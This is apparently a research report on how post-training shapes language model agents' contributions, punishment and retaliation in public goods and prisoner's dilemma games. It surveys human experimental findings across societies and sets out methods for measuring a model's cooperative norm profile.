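# Cooperation, punishment and retaliation in language model agents: how post-training shapes them and how they compare with human norms

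## The games and the training stages

Companies train language models to be helpful assistants, mostly by rewarding good answers to a single user. Many of these models now work as agents among other agents, where they may need to contribute to a shared benefit, may free ride by taking the benefit without contributing, and may harm one another. What does their training as assistants teach them about contributing, punishing free riders and responding to harm? Economists study the same behavior in people with the public goods game, in which each player keeps some money or puts it into a common pool. Researchers have begun to run this game with language models as the players. The results depend on the game's arithmetic and the stages of a model's training, so this section explains both.

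### The public goods game

Each of n players receives an endowment of y tokens. All of them decide at the same moment how many tokens to contribute. The experimenter then multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, write the earnings of player i as

πᵢ = y − gᵢ + a(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ), with 0 < a < 1 < na

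Here gᵢ is the player's own contribution and a is the marginal per-capita return, the amount each player gets back for each token put in the pool. The two inequalities create the dilemma. Since a is below 1, a player loses 1 − a on every token contributed, whatever the others do, so someone who cares only about their own earnings will contribute nothing. But the group as a whole gets back more than one token for each token contributed, because na is above 1.

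The worked numbers below use the parameters of Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, who ran the game in sixteen cities: four players, 20 tokens each, and a return of 0.4. A contributed token costs its giver 0.6 and brings the other three players 1.2 between them. If every player gives either everything or nothing, the possible outcomes are these:

| Players who give all 20 | Each giver earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
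|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

If all four players give, each earns 32 tokens, and if none give, each keeps 20. A lone free rider earns 44, while the three givers earn 24 each. A player who switches from giving to free riding gains 12 tokens, however many others give.

Experimenters can raise *a* so that players lose less by giving. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had language models play in groups of three or five with returns between 0.4 and 0.8. Each player has one unit and can only give or keep it, so the study's "contribution rate" is the share of decisions in which a player gives. In the sixteen-city game, it would be the share of the endowment that a player contributes.

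### Paying to punish

The version with punishment adds a second stage. Players see what each of the others contributed and may then assign up to ten deduction points to any other member. Each point costs the punisher one token and removes three tokens from the target.

The lone free rider in the earlier example has 44 tokens and would have had 32 by giving. Four punishment points cancel the gain by bringing the free rider back to 32, and five make free riding a loss by leaving 29. The points can come from different people. If each of the three givers assigns two, the free rider drops to 26 and the givers drop to 22. The free rider still ends the round with more than the givers but with less than contributing would have earned, and the incentive to contribute depends on the second comparison.

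Every punishment point destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, so punishment makes the group poorer within the round. It can make up for that loss later if it changes what people contribute. Suppose one giver pays for all five points, and the free rider contributes the full 20 tokens in the next round. That contribution returns 8 tokens to each of the other players, so the punisher gains 3 tokens overall, while the two givers who didn't punish gain 8 each. Each of the three would therefore rather that another did the punishing, and if all of them wait, nobody does it.

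Researchers call this the second-order free-rider problem. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* includes possible retaliation in the costs of punishing, which makes standing by even more attractive. A group could punish those who fail to punish, but that is also costly, so members again have a reason to leave it to others.

Fehr and Gächter work out what purely selfish players would do by reasoning backward from the end of the round. Punishing costs money and nothing comes after it, so a selfish player never punishes. The other players foresee this and ignore the threat, so everyone contributes zero, just as they would with no punishment stage. There is another equilibrium in which everyone contributes because each would punish anyone who did not, but no selfish player would carry out that threat. If a player pays to punish in a final round, then, something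 other than its own earnings must explain the choice. The explanation may be a sense of fairness, a wish for revenge or a misreading of the rules. Misreading is worth considering when the player is a language model.

A player can also respond to a free rider without paying anything, by no longer contributing. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes withdrawal and punishment as the two main responses to free riding and finds withdrawal more destructive, because those who withdraw also lose the benefits of cooperation. Withdrawal also harms the other contributors, whereas deduction points can be aimed at the free rider alone. In the table, when one of three givers stops giving, that player's earnings rise from 24 to 36, the free rider's fall from 44 to 36, and those of the two remaining givers fall from 24 to 16 each.

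The cost of punishment differs between experiments. In Fehr and Gächter's own version, each point removes a tenth of what the target earned in the first stage, and the punisher pays from one token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. Counts of points from the two designs are therefore comparable only after they are converted into tokens spent and tokens removed.

### The prisoner's dilemma and repeated play

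Much of the research on language models uses a simpler game, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, defines the game by the order of four payoffs, T > R > P > S. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Two cooperators get R each, and two defectors get P each. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

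The public goods game has the same structure with more players. If the other three players all make the same choice, the fourth player's possible payoffs are 44, 32, 20 and 8.

Repeating the game can make cooperation rational. Suppose all four players contribute everything until someone free rides, and nobody contributes after that. The first player to free ride gains 12 tokens at once but loses 12 in every later round, earning 20 instead of 32. If the chance of another round is always p, the expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p). This is at least one when p is at least one half, so a selfish player then does at least as well by continuing to contribute.

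Knowing which round is last removes this incentive to cooperate. In the last of ten rounds, selfish players give nothing because there are no later rounds to affect. In the ninth, they know that no one will give in the tenth, so they again give nothing. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, and it requires only an agreed upper limit on the number of rounds. Fehr and Gächter told their subjects that the game would last exactly ten rounds so that selfish calculation could not explain any cooperation or punishment they saw.

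The argument depends on each player being certain that the others are rational and selfish, and that the others are certain of this too. According to *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a small chance that one's partner is following a simple reciprocal rule can make it rational to cooperate until close to the end. In long games, people behave similarly whether or not they know the number of rounds, except in the last few.

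The best-known reciprocal rule is tit for tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy the other player's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, though it came only fourteenth of fifty in a later tournament on nearly the same terms. Its weakness is that when two players both use it, a single defection makes them keep taking turns to defect, because each copies the other's last move.

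Repeating a game allows cooperation but does not guarantee it. The folk theorem, a standard result on repeated games, implies that equilibria exist with any share of mutual cooperation from none to all, and permanent defection is always one of them. Finding out which pattern a group of language models will settle into therefore requires running the games. Liu and colleagues told their models that each round had a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another, and recorded 200 rounds without announcing the stopping point. At that probability, a threat to stop contributing permanently could sustain full contribution in every version of the public goods game they used.

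### What each training stage rewards

Developers train an assistant in stages and can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each one. Successive checkpoints of one model form a lineage. Researchers can run the same game on each checkpoint in a lineage to see at which stage behavior changes. The Olmo 3 models suit this because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released the checkpoints and training data for every stage (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

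The first stage produces a base model, trained to predict the next token of text. Olmo 3's was trained on nearly six trillion tokens. Such a corpus probably includes generous people, feuds and game theory textbooks, and the training objective favours one of these over another only when the context makes it more probable. Base training can also include assistant-style text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for later stages. Comparing that base model with its successors may therefore understate how assistant-style text affects behaviour.

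Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, whether or not they are good. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.2 million examples for the Instruct version of Olmo 3, which is meant for ordinary chat. Some of them come from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so the new model can pick up habits from those older ones.

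In preference optimisation, a person or another model judges which of two answers is better, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict such judgments and then train the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. Olmo 3 Instruct was trained on about 260,000 pairs, some of them judged by a GPT model, and its developers adjusted the data to encourage short answers. Both methods favour answers that a judge likes to read, and nobody's earnings depend on those answers.

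Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards correct results. The model writes out its working at length, and a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code the model wrote. Olmo 3 uses a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. This stage used about 105,000 prompts. Some were general chat prompts, whose answers no program can verify, so the reward was not purely for correctness.

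The training stages sometimes branch. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* notes that fine-tuning for Olmo 3 Instruct started from a checkpoint already trained to imitate long reasoning, while another branch, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues include the Instruct branch among their seven lineages, so for that model their step from base to supervised fine-tuning contains two rounds of imitation training, one of them on reasoning.

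None of these standard stages specifically rewards play against other agents. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, observe that developers train today's agents from a single-agent perspective, which treats any other agent as part of a fixed environment. That assumption fails in a public goods game, where punishing a free rider is useful only because the free rider may change its behavior.

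Some developers now train models to work in teams. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 to direct up to 100 subagents. The three reward terms are task performance, working in parallel, and finishing. None of them concerns what one agent gains at another's expense, so the training rewards coordination toward a shared goal but doesn't include the conflict of interest in a public goods game.

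A standard assistant's behavior in such a game is thus a by-product of training. It may come from the base model's text, the example answers, a judge's preference for considerate replies, or practice at the kind of calculation that identifies a gain of 12 tokens.

### The norm profile

A single score for "cooperativeness" would hide most of this. A norm profile describes a player, human or model, by four measures.

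The level of contribution is the share of the endowment that a player gives. The response to others' contributions is how that share changes when the others give more or less. A conditional cooperator gives more when the others give more, and less when they give less. Two players can both average 10 tokens even if one gives 10 in every round and the other matches the group, giving anywhere from 0 to 20. In a group of free riders, the first would keep giving 10 and the second would stop giving.

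To classify whom players punish, this report uses the definitions of Herrmann and colleagues, which compare the target's contribution with the punisher's. A player punishes by paying to reduce another player's earnings. This is punishment of free riding if the target contributed less than the punisher, and antisocial punishment if the target contributed as much or more. The group's average contribution does not affect the classification. If a player who gave 5 tokens punishes one who gave 10, the punishment is antisocial even if everyone else gave 20.

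The response to being harmed includes retaliation, in which a player answers harm with harm, either by paying to punish or by ceasing to contribute. Writers on the prisoner's dilemma often use "punish" to mean defecting in return, which is the second kind. Paid retaliation can overlap with antisocial punishment. Players in the sixteen-city experiment never learned who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects, and a low contributor who retaliated by punishing them was also punishing antisocially. Antisocial punishment is identified by how much the target had contributed, and retaliation by what had happened to the punisher in the previous round. Where a game has no punishment stage, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, a player can retaliate only by withdrawing cooperation, and the choice of whom to punish cannot be measured.

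## What people do: conditional cooperation and punishment across societies

People contribute more in public goods games than purely selfish players would. Groups usually begin by contributing 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens and give less in later rounds, as Nikiforakis (2004) notes in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*. Observing ordinary play is not enough to explain the generous start or the decline, because a player who gives 5 tokens after the others gave 5 may be copying them or may always give 5.

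### How people respond to what others give

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, found a way to tell these apart. They had 44 students at the University of Zurich play the four-player game with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. Each student chose an ordinary contribution and also filled in a table with 21 rows, stating what he or she would give for each average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. They played only once, so nobody could use the table to build a reputation or influence a later round.

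To make the table affect earnings, the experimenters used a die roll to pick one player in each group whose contribution came from the table. The other three gave the amounts they had chosen without it. Suppose those three chose 4, 6 and 8 tokens. Their average is 6, so the experimenters look up the fourth player's entry for 6. If it is 5, the pool holds 23 tokens and each player gets back 9.2. Someone who cares only about money should enter zero in all 21 rows, because nothing in the table can change what the others give.

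Thirteen of the 44 students did that. Twenty-two students, half of the total, were conditional cooperators. Six had hump-shaped tables, in which they roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these descriptions.

Most conditional cooperators did not fully match the others. Only four copied the others' average exactly, and 11.9 per cent of all conditional cooperators' entries were above it. Fischbacher and colleagues call this a self-serving bias. How common this bias appears depends partly on how researchers sort the tables. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) report a classification that puts 38.8 per cent of participants in a group matching others exactly or almost exactly.

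Some critics doubt that the table measures a wish to reciprocate. People also fill in rising numbers when their groupmates are computers, which gain nothing from a contribution. Some apparent conditional cooperators may therefore have misunderstood the game, or taken the column of rising numbers as a hint to write rising numbers themselves. The Zurich students had all answered ten questions about the payoffs correctly before they began, which makes confusion about the arithmetic less likely but doesn't rule out that they followed the hint. A better check is whether a person's table predicts what they do in ordinary play, which a later experiment in Zurich tested.

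### Why contributions decline

In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) had 140 students fill in the table and play ten ordinary rounds, in groups that changed every round. In each round the students guessed what the others would give and earned a little extra for a good guess. Half of the sessions began with the table and half with the ten rounds. The order made no detectable difference to the tables, so playing ten rounds with disappointing groupmates had not changed what students said they would do if others gave.

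The tables predicted play, but only moderately. People whose tables rose more steeply tended to respond more strongly to their own guesses in the ten rounds, with a rank correlation of 0.39. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.) The predictions improved when Fischbacher and Gächter left out the tenth of students whose tables fitted no type.

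Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by roughly 0.6 tokens a round, with a decline in all six sessions. The economist James Andreoni had found in 1988 that contributions recover when the experimenter restarts the game. This is evidence against the explanation that people slowly learn that free riding earns them more, since they would probably not have forgotten that so soon. Players might instead grow more pessimistic regardless of what others do, or free riders might lead others to contribute less.

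Fischbacher and Gächter tested these last two explanations by simulation. They first estimated how people revise their guesses:

new guess = 0.118 + 0.569 × previous guess + 0.415 × what the others gave last round

The two weights add up to almost exactly 1, so if everyone gave just what they expected the others to give, guesses and contributions would both stay roughly where they started. This is what happened in the simulation, so pessimism is not the cause of the decline. When the simulated players instead followed the students' real tables, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory.

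Free riders turned out not to be necessary either. The average student's table is close to a straight line:

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average contribution

If everyone in a group followed this line and expected the others to repeat what they gave last time, contributions starting at 8 tokens would fall to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and settle at about 1.7. Most of the cooperation would disappear in three rounds, even without free riders, because each person gives somewhat less than they expect from the others. Real groups decline more slowly because people move their guesses only partway toward what others just gave, and because in actual play they match others more closely than their tables imply. Free riders speed up the decline and keep it going in the last rounds, when the group of identical players would have levelled off.

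A group of conditional cooperators can end up contributing about as little as a group of free riders, and two groups with the same average contribution in round one can contribute quite different amounts in later rounds.

### Conditional cooperation in other countries

Kocher, Cherry and colleagues (2007), in *Conditional cooperation on three continents*, gave the table to 36 students in each of three places, North Carolina, Tyrol and Tokyo, using groups of three and a return of 0.6. Their results appear below with the two from Zurich.

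| Place | Students | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Hump-shaped | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich, 2001 | 44 | 50% | 30% | 14% | 7% |
| Zurich, 2009 | 140 | 55% | 23% | 12% | 10% |
| North Carolina | 36 | 81% | 8% | 0% | 11% |
| Tyrol | 36 | 44% | 22% | 11% | 22% |
| Tokyo | 36 | 42% | 36% | 11% | 11% |

The American students look like an exception. Nearly twice as many of them were conditional cooperators as in Tyrol or Tokyo, and their tables came closer to full matching. But their ordinary contributions (8.1 tokens on average) did not differ significantly from those in Tyrol (7.5) and Tokyo (7.2), so recording only these contributions would have missed the difference.

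Thirty-six students at one university is a small sample, however, and later work does not show Americans standing out in this way. *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies* (Weber, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) compared 360 students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern in all four countries, and its share did not differ significantly between them, though the share of free riders varied somewhat. In the Moroccan and Turkish tables, contributions rose a little less steeply with those of others.

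The students differed most in how much they expected others to contribute. The British and American students expected more than the Moroccan and Turkish students did, and also gave more. Weber and colleagues attribute most of the gap in contributions to these beliefs. Because the game was anonymous and played only once, the beliefs can only have come from life outside the laboratory. National surveys show a similar pattern. About 5 or 6 per cent of people in Britain and the United States think most people try to take advantage of them, compared with 14 per cent in Turkey and 20 per cent in Morocco. Weber and colleagues also cite an Italian experiment in which northerners and southerners had similar tables but northerners expected more cooperation.

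The largest body of evidence comes from *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018), which pooled 17 replications of the Zurich experiment, with more than 7,000 people in total. Conditional cooperation was the main pattern, free riding was frequent, and very few people gave a substantial amount regardless of what others gave. Most of the replications come from rich Western countries. Weber and colleagues put the average share of conditional cooperators at 59 per cent in 20 Western samples and 51 per cent in five others, a difference that could easily be chance. Free riders were more common in the Western samples (21 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in the others).

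*Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* reports that most people who move second in a two-player game change their strategy when the payoffs change. They return cooperation more often when defecting would gain them little or would hurt the other player a lot. The same person can be a conditional cooperator under one set of payoffs and a free rider under another, so shares of types are comparable only between games with similar payoffs.

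### Adding punishment

If contributions decline because people refuse to give more than others, letting them punish free riders might stop the decline, and it did in an experiment that Fehr and Gächter published in 2000. In groups that changed members every round, students gave an average of 3.7 tokens when they could not punish each other and 11.5 when they could. By the final round, the averages were 1.9 and about 12. People punished free riders more heavily the further their contributions fell below what the group was giving.

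Some people may have punished others in order to benefit from their better behavior later. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), the same two economists ruled out this benefit by arranging the groups so that no two people met twice. People still paid to punish, and contributions rose again. The usual explanation for the punishment is anger at being exploited. For several years, the natural conclusion was that people everywhere would punish those who contributed too little to a common pool if they were able to.

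Nearly all the evidence came from the United States and Western Europe before Herrmann and colleagues ran the game with 1,120 undergraduates in sixteen cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, with or without punishment, and played for real money. The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens and the difference between the two conditions, which is calculated from their figures.

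| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
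| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

Without punishment, average contributions in the cities ranged from 4.9 to 11.5 tokens and fell over time almost everywhere. With punishment, they ranged from 5.7 to 18.0 tokens, or 29 to 90 per cent of the endowment, and held steady or rose. Punishment stabilised contributions in every city, but at a low level in some. In five of the sixteen cities, average contributions did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

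How much people give without punishment is a poor predictor of how much they will give with it. Students in Minsk, Dnipropetrovsk and Muscat gave more than students in Boston when nobody could punish, but far less when everybody could. Students in Melbourne gave the least without punishment, and their contributions rose the most when it was added.

### Whom people punish

The cities differed little in how they treated free riders. In Boston, students spent an average of 0.96 tokens on punishing someone who had contributed 1 to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 on someone who had contributed 11 to 20 tokens less. Spending was similar in the other cities, and the differences between cities were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

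The cities differed most in antisocial punishment, which was rare in Boston and Melbourne but common in Muscat and Athens. In some cities it was as harsh as the punishment of free riders.

Contributions were lower in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Herrmann and colleagues also found that low contributors raised their contributions less for each punishment point they received in cities where antisocial punishment was more common (rank correlation −0.87). One likely reason is that contributing more doesn't protect people from punishment if high contributors are punished too. Another is that people in different places may feel more or less shame when others punish them.

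The sixteen cities differ in many ways, so correlations between them are weak evidence that antisocial punishment lowers contributions. Comparisons between the 273 groups are better evidence. After controlling for first-round contributions, each extra point of average punishment aimed at free riders was associated with average contributions 0.5 tokens higher over the remaining rounds, and each extra point of antisocial punishment with contributions 2.2 tokens lower. When Herrmann and colleagues compared only groups within the same city, contributions were still 1.3 tokens lower for each extra point of antisocial punishment. A small amount of antisocial punishment can therefore offset a larger amount of punishment aimed at free riders.

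Causation may also run the other way. In cities where students later spent more on antisocial punishment, they had already given less in the first round, before any punishment (rank correlation −0.78). These students may have expected the punishment, or low expectations and antisocial punishment may share a cause outside the laboratory.

The definition of antisocial punishment also affects the results. If two players both contribute nothing and one punishes the other, the punishment counts as antisocial because they contributed the same amount. Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, reanalysed the sixteen-city data by absolute contribution and found that free riders do punish one another. Across the cities, players usually received 0.05 to 0.10 fewer tokens of punishment for each extra token they gave, and nowhere did giving more attract more punishment. In Riyadh and Muscat, giving more made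 no significant difference. So in most places, some of what looks like hostility to cooperators is punishment of people who gave little.

Two results support the finding despite this. Andrews also found that low contributors were more willing than high contributors to punish those who gave everything. An earlier reanalysis, by Fu and Putterman in 2018, reached similar results when it counted only "perverse" punishment, meaning punishment of people who had given more than their group's average. That definition leaves out punishment between players who all give nothing. When measuring a language model, it is sensible to record the contributions of both punisher and target, so that either definition can be applied.

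Andrews's analysis also found that in many cities, contrary to a common view, people who contributed more were not more likely to punish. Full contributors punished free riders most often, but free riders also punished other free riders. A player's contributions therefore don't show whether he or she will pay to enforce contributions.

### Why people punish contributors

Revenge is the best supported explanation for antisocial punishment. Herrmann and colleagues found that people who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next, even after controlling for what the punisher and target had contributed. The effect was clear in seven cities and weaker in two. In six others it was in the same direction but could have been due to chance, and in one it was in the opposite direction. People taking revenge presumably targeted high contributors because they were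 the most likely to have punished them.

Revenge does not explain all punishment, since some people punish partners who have taken nothing from them. *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* found that in a two-player stealing game between players with no shared history, Americans almost never paid to harm a partner who had not stolen from them. Indian players did so about ten times as often, and they punished thieves and non-thieves at similar rates when stealing had not left them worse off than their partner.

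One-shot public goods games give mixed evidence on whether the large differences in antisocial punishment across the sixteen cities grew out of feuds. Weber and colleagues added a single round of punishment to their four-country experiment and found only small differences, as one would expect if feuds were the cause, even though there had been a good deal of antisocial punishment in Istanbul in the repeated game. The comparison isn't clean, because each token spent on punishment removed two from the target in the newer experiment and three in the older one. Weber and colleagues also cite one-shot experiments by Gächter and Herrmann, who found antisocial punishment in Russia and almost none in Switzerland.

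Herrmann and colleagues list several other possible motives. Punishment costs the punisher one token and the target three, so punishing anyone improves the punisher's position relative to the target by two tokens, which may appeal to competitive people. Low contributors may resent generous ones for making them look bad. Some punishers may want to push a fellow contributor to give still more, which fits the finding that in most cities people who gave more received lighter antisocial punishment. In societies where people deal mainly with a close circle, students may have treated the strangers in their group as outsiders.

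Conformity may also explain antisocial punishment, since people may punish anyone who cooperates more or less than most others do. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* tested this by varying how many players cooperated. More cooperation led to more antisocial punishment, whereas across cities antisocial punishment is more common where cooperation is low. The paper suggests that antisocial punishment may cause the low cooperation in those cities rather than result from it. The experiment used a two-player prisoner's dilemma, and the paper acknowledges that pressure to conform may be stronger in larger groups.

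How people punish, and whether it helps, depends on circumstances as well as motives. According to *The cost of noise*, people punish more when the effects of punishment are uncertain, but much of the increase is antisocial and contributions do not improve. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran two games in Southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is traditionally high. In the standard game it damaged cooperation, as it had in Athens. In the other game, the lowest contribution in the group determined everyone's return. Punishment worked well there, and people punished less, gave more and ended up better off. A free rider in that game lowers everyone's return, so the group has a stronger common interest in raising the lowest contribution. The effect of these players' norms therefore depended heavily on the rules of the game.

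### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the students' societies. They measured civic norms using World Values Survey questions about how justifiable people find tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and the rule of law using an index of confidence in contracts, police and courts. Students from countries with stronger civic norms punished free riders more and contributors less. Those from countries with a stronger rule of law also punished contributors less, but their punishment of free riders was not significantly different.

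The paper concludes that informal punishment and formal law complement each other. People who can rely on courts have less need of revenge, so they can use punishment among themselves to support cooperation. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the statistics make it look. The analysis covers around 20,000 decisions on antisocial punishment, but they come from only fifteen countries, and every student in a country is assigned the same national scores. The margins of error treat each group of four as independent and don't allow for the many other things that students in one country share. A measure of how collectivist a society is also predicts antisocial punishment.

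### When people can punish back

Punishers in the sixteen cities were anonymous, but outside the laboratory people often know who punished them. Nikiforakis added a third stage in which players saw how many punishment points each of the others had given them and could pay to retaliate. Players' ID numbers changed every round, so they could not carry a feud into the next.

In groups that changed members each round, people punished 136 times out of 1,080 opportunities. Those who were punished retaliated in a quarter of these cases. More than half of the retaliations were exactly as large as the original punishment, and 13 per cent were larger.

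That was enough to remove most of the benefit. Average contributions rose in two of the three sessions and fell in the other. Nikiforakis reports an overall rise from 3.59 tokens without punishment to 3.77 with both kinds, although the second figure comes to about 5.0 when calculated from his session averages. Either figure is far below the 10.4 tokens in his comparison group, where nobody could punish back. Contributions also declined over the ten rounds, as they do without any punishment.

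The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), attributes this mainly to cooperators becoming less willing to punish free riders. Groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all. In the earlier data, three quarters of punishments went unanswered, so the fear of retaliation seems to have done more damage than retaliation itself. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that in recent evolutionary models, too, punishment between peers is less likely to raise a group's earnings, even in the long run, when players have many ways to retaliate.

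### Choosing a group with sanctions

*The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006) reports an experiment in which participants chose before each round between a group with no sanctions and one whose members could reward and punish each other. Most chose the group without sanctions at first, but contributions there collapsed, while members of the other group cooperated strongly. By the end, almost everyone had moved to the group with sanctions.

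Moving may itself have helped, since the first to arrive were people willing to be held to account, and later arrivals joined a group where a norm was already working. The experiment took place in Germany, where antisocial punishment is low. Participants in Athens or Riyadh, where contributions were no higher with punishment than without it, would have had much less reason to move, and the experiment does not show whether they would have done so.

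### Beyond students

Most of these players were students. Herrmann and colleagues chose undergraduates of similar age and middle-class background so that age, schooling and wealth would explain less of the difference between cities. "Athens" in the table therefore means one group of students in Athens. Weber and colleagues also used students, noting that cooperation tends to increase with age and that a representative sample would need about 1,000 people per country.

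Evidence from non-Western societies is thinner but broadly consistent with the Western findings. Weber and colleagues cite work in Ethiopia, where members of groups managing community forests showed rates of conditional cooperation similar to those in Western samples. The widest study of punishment, Henrich and colleagues' *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), covered fifteen populations, many of them small societies of foragers, herders or farmers. It used games about dividing money rather than public goods games. In every population, some people paid to punish unequal divisions, and punishment increased as the divisions became more unequal. The amount of punishment varied widely, and populations that punished more also tended to be more generous.

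Some people in such bargaining experiments also reject offers of more than half. Herrmann and colleagues see a possible parallel to antisocial punishment, because people may distrust someone who seems too generous.

### Which people to compare a model with

Whether a language model is more or less cooperative than people depends on which people it is compared with. Across the sixteen cities, weighted equally, the average contribution was 8.6 tokens without punishment and 12.9 with it, a gain of 4.3. Contributions were more than 5 tokens higher with punishment in nine cities, but in the other seven they were less than 2.5 tokens higher or slightly lower. A model that matched the overall average would therefore not closely match any city in the table.

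Some findings about people can serve as a general standard for models. Most people give more when others do, though not quite as much as the others, and people in every city studied will pay to punish free riders. A model that gives the same amount whatever others do, or never punishes anyone, would be unusual in any of these groups. Antisocial punishment and the effect of punishment on contributions vary between groups, so on these measures a model can only be compared with the range of human results.

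Models and people must also be compared under the same rules. The same student may punish differently if the game lasts one round instead of ten, if punishers are anonymous instead of known, or if each token spent on punishment takes two tokens from the target instead of three. Human results shift with each of these rules, so when a model and people play under different rules, a difference in their behavior may be due only to the rules.

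## How to measure a model's norm profile

The first step in measuring a model is to pick a human experiment and copy its rules. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave models the sixteen-city game with the same parameters and compared their contributions with those of 96 students in St. Gallen. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) does the same for rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, keeping the payoffs, instructions and scoring of the human studies. St. Gallen is only one of the sixteen cities, and punishment worked well there. Because all sixteen used the same rules, one set of model runs can be compared with the results from every city.

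In some designs, the return changes during the game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the German experiment in which players choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Each group's pool is multiplied by 1.6, so the return on a token depends on how many players join. It is 0.23 in a group of seven, 0.8 in a group of two, and 1.6 for a player alone. Contributing everything is therefore in a lone player's own interest, but that player still counts as a high contributor.

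### Instructions and goals

In the neutral prompt, Teo calls the game a "decision task" with a "shared pot" and never mentions cooperation or public goods. The prompt gives the payoffs and what each player gave in earlier rounds, and the model must reply with a whole number from 0 to 20. Teo wrote four versions of the punishment stage with identical payoffs, describing the action as punishing, deducting, charging fees or assigning points.

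Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, recommend other practices from human experiments, such as worked examples and comprehension questions. They advise against giving the model a persona unless personas are the subject of the study. They also advise letting the model write its own number instead of choosing from a list of amounts. Offering a list changed answers significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons across four models and five kinds of decision.

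Asking the comprehension questions in a separate conversation is safer, because working out the payoffs may change how a model plays. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety scenarios based on games, reports that adding numerical payoffs to a realistic story pushed models toward self-interested play.

The prompt may also state a goal. Economists pay people real money but leave them to decide how much they care about it. An instruction to maximise points removes that choice, so the game then measures obedience as much as any norm. Liu and colleagues' prompts for repeated play state the aim of maximising long-run points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues state no aim. Wang and colleagues favour describing the payment scheme that human participants would get, though they suspect that leaving it out changes little. For a norm profile, the main runs should explain the payoffs and state no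 goal. A second set can add the instruction to maximise points, to measure how much it changes the model's behaviour.

### One-shot, scripted or live play

A model can make a single decision, respond to a past that the researcher wrote, or play against other models.

| Format | What the model sees | What it measures best |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | The rules, and perhaps what the others will give | Opening contribution; response to others' contributions |
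| Scripted history | Past rounds that the researcher chose | Whom the model punishes; response to being harmed |
| Live play | Past rounds that the players produced | Trend over time; whether punishment raises contributions |

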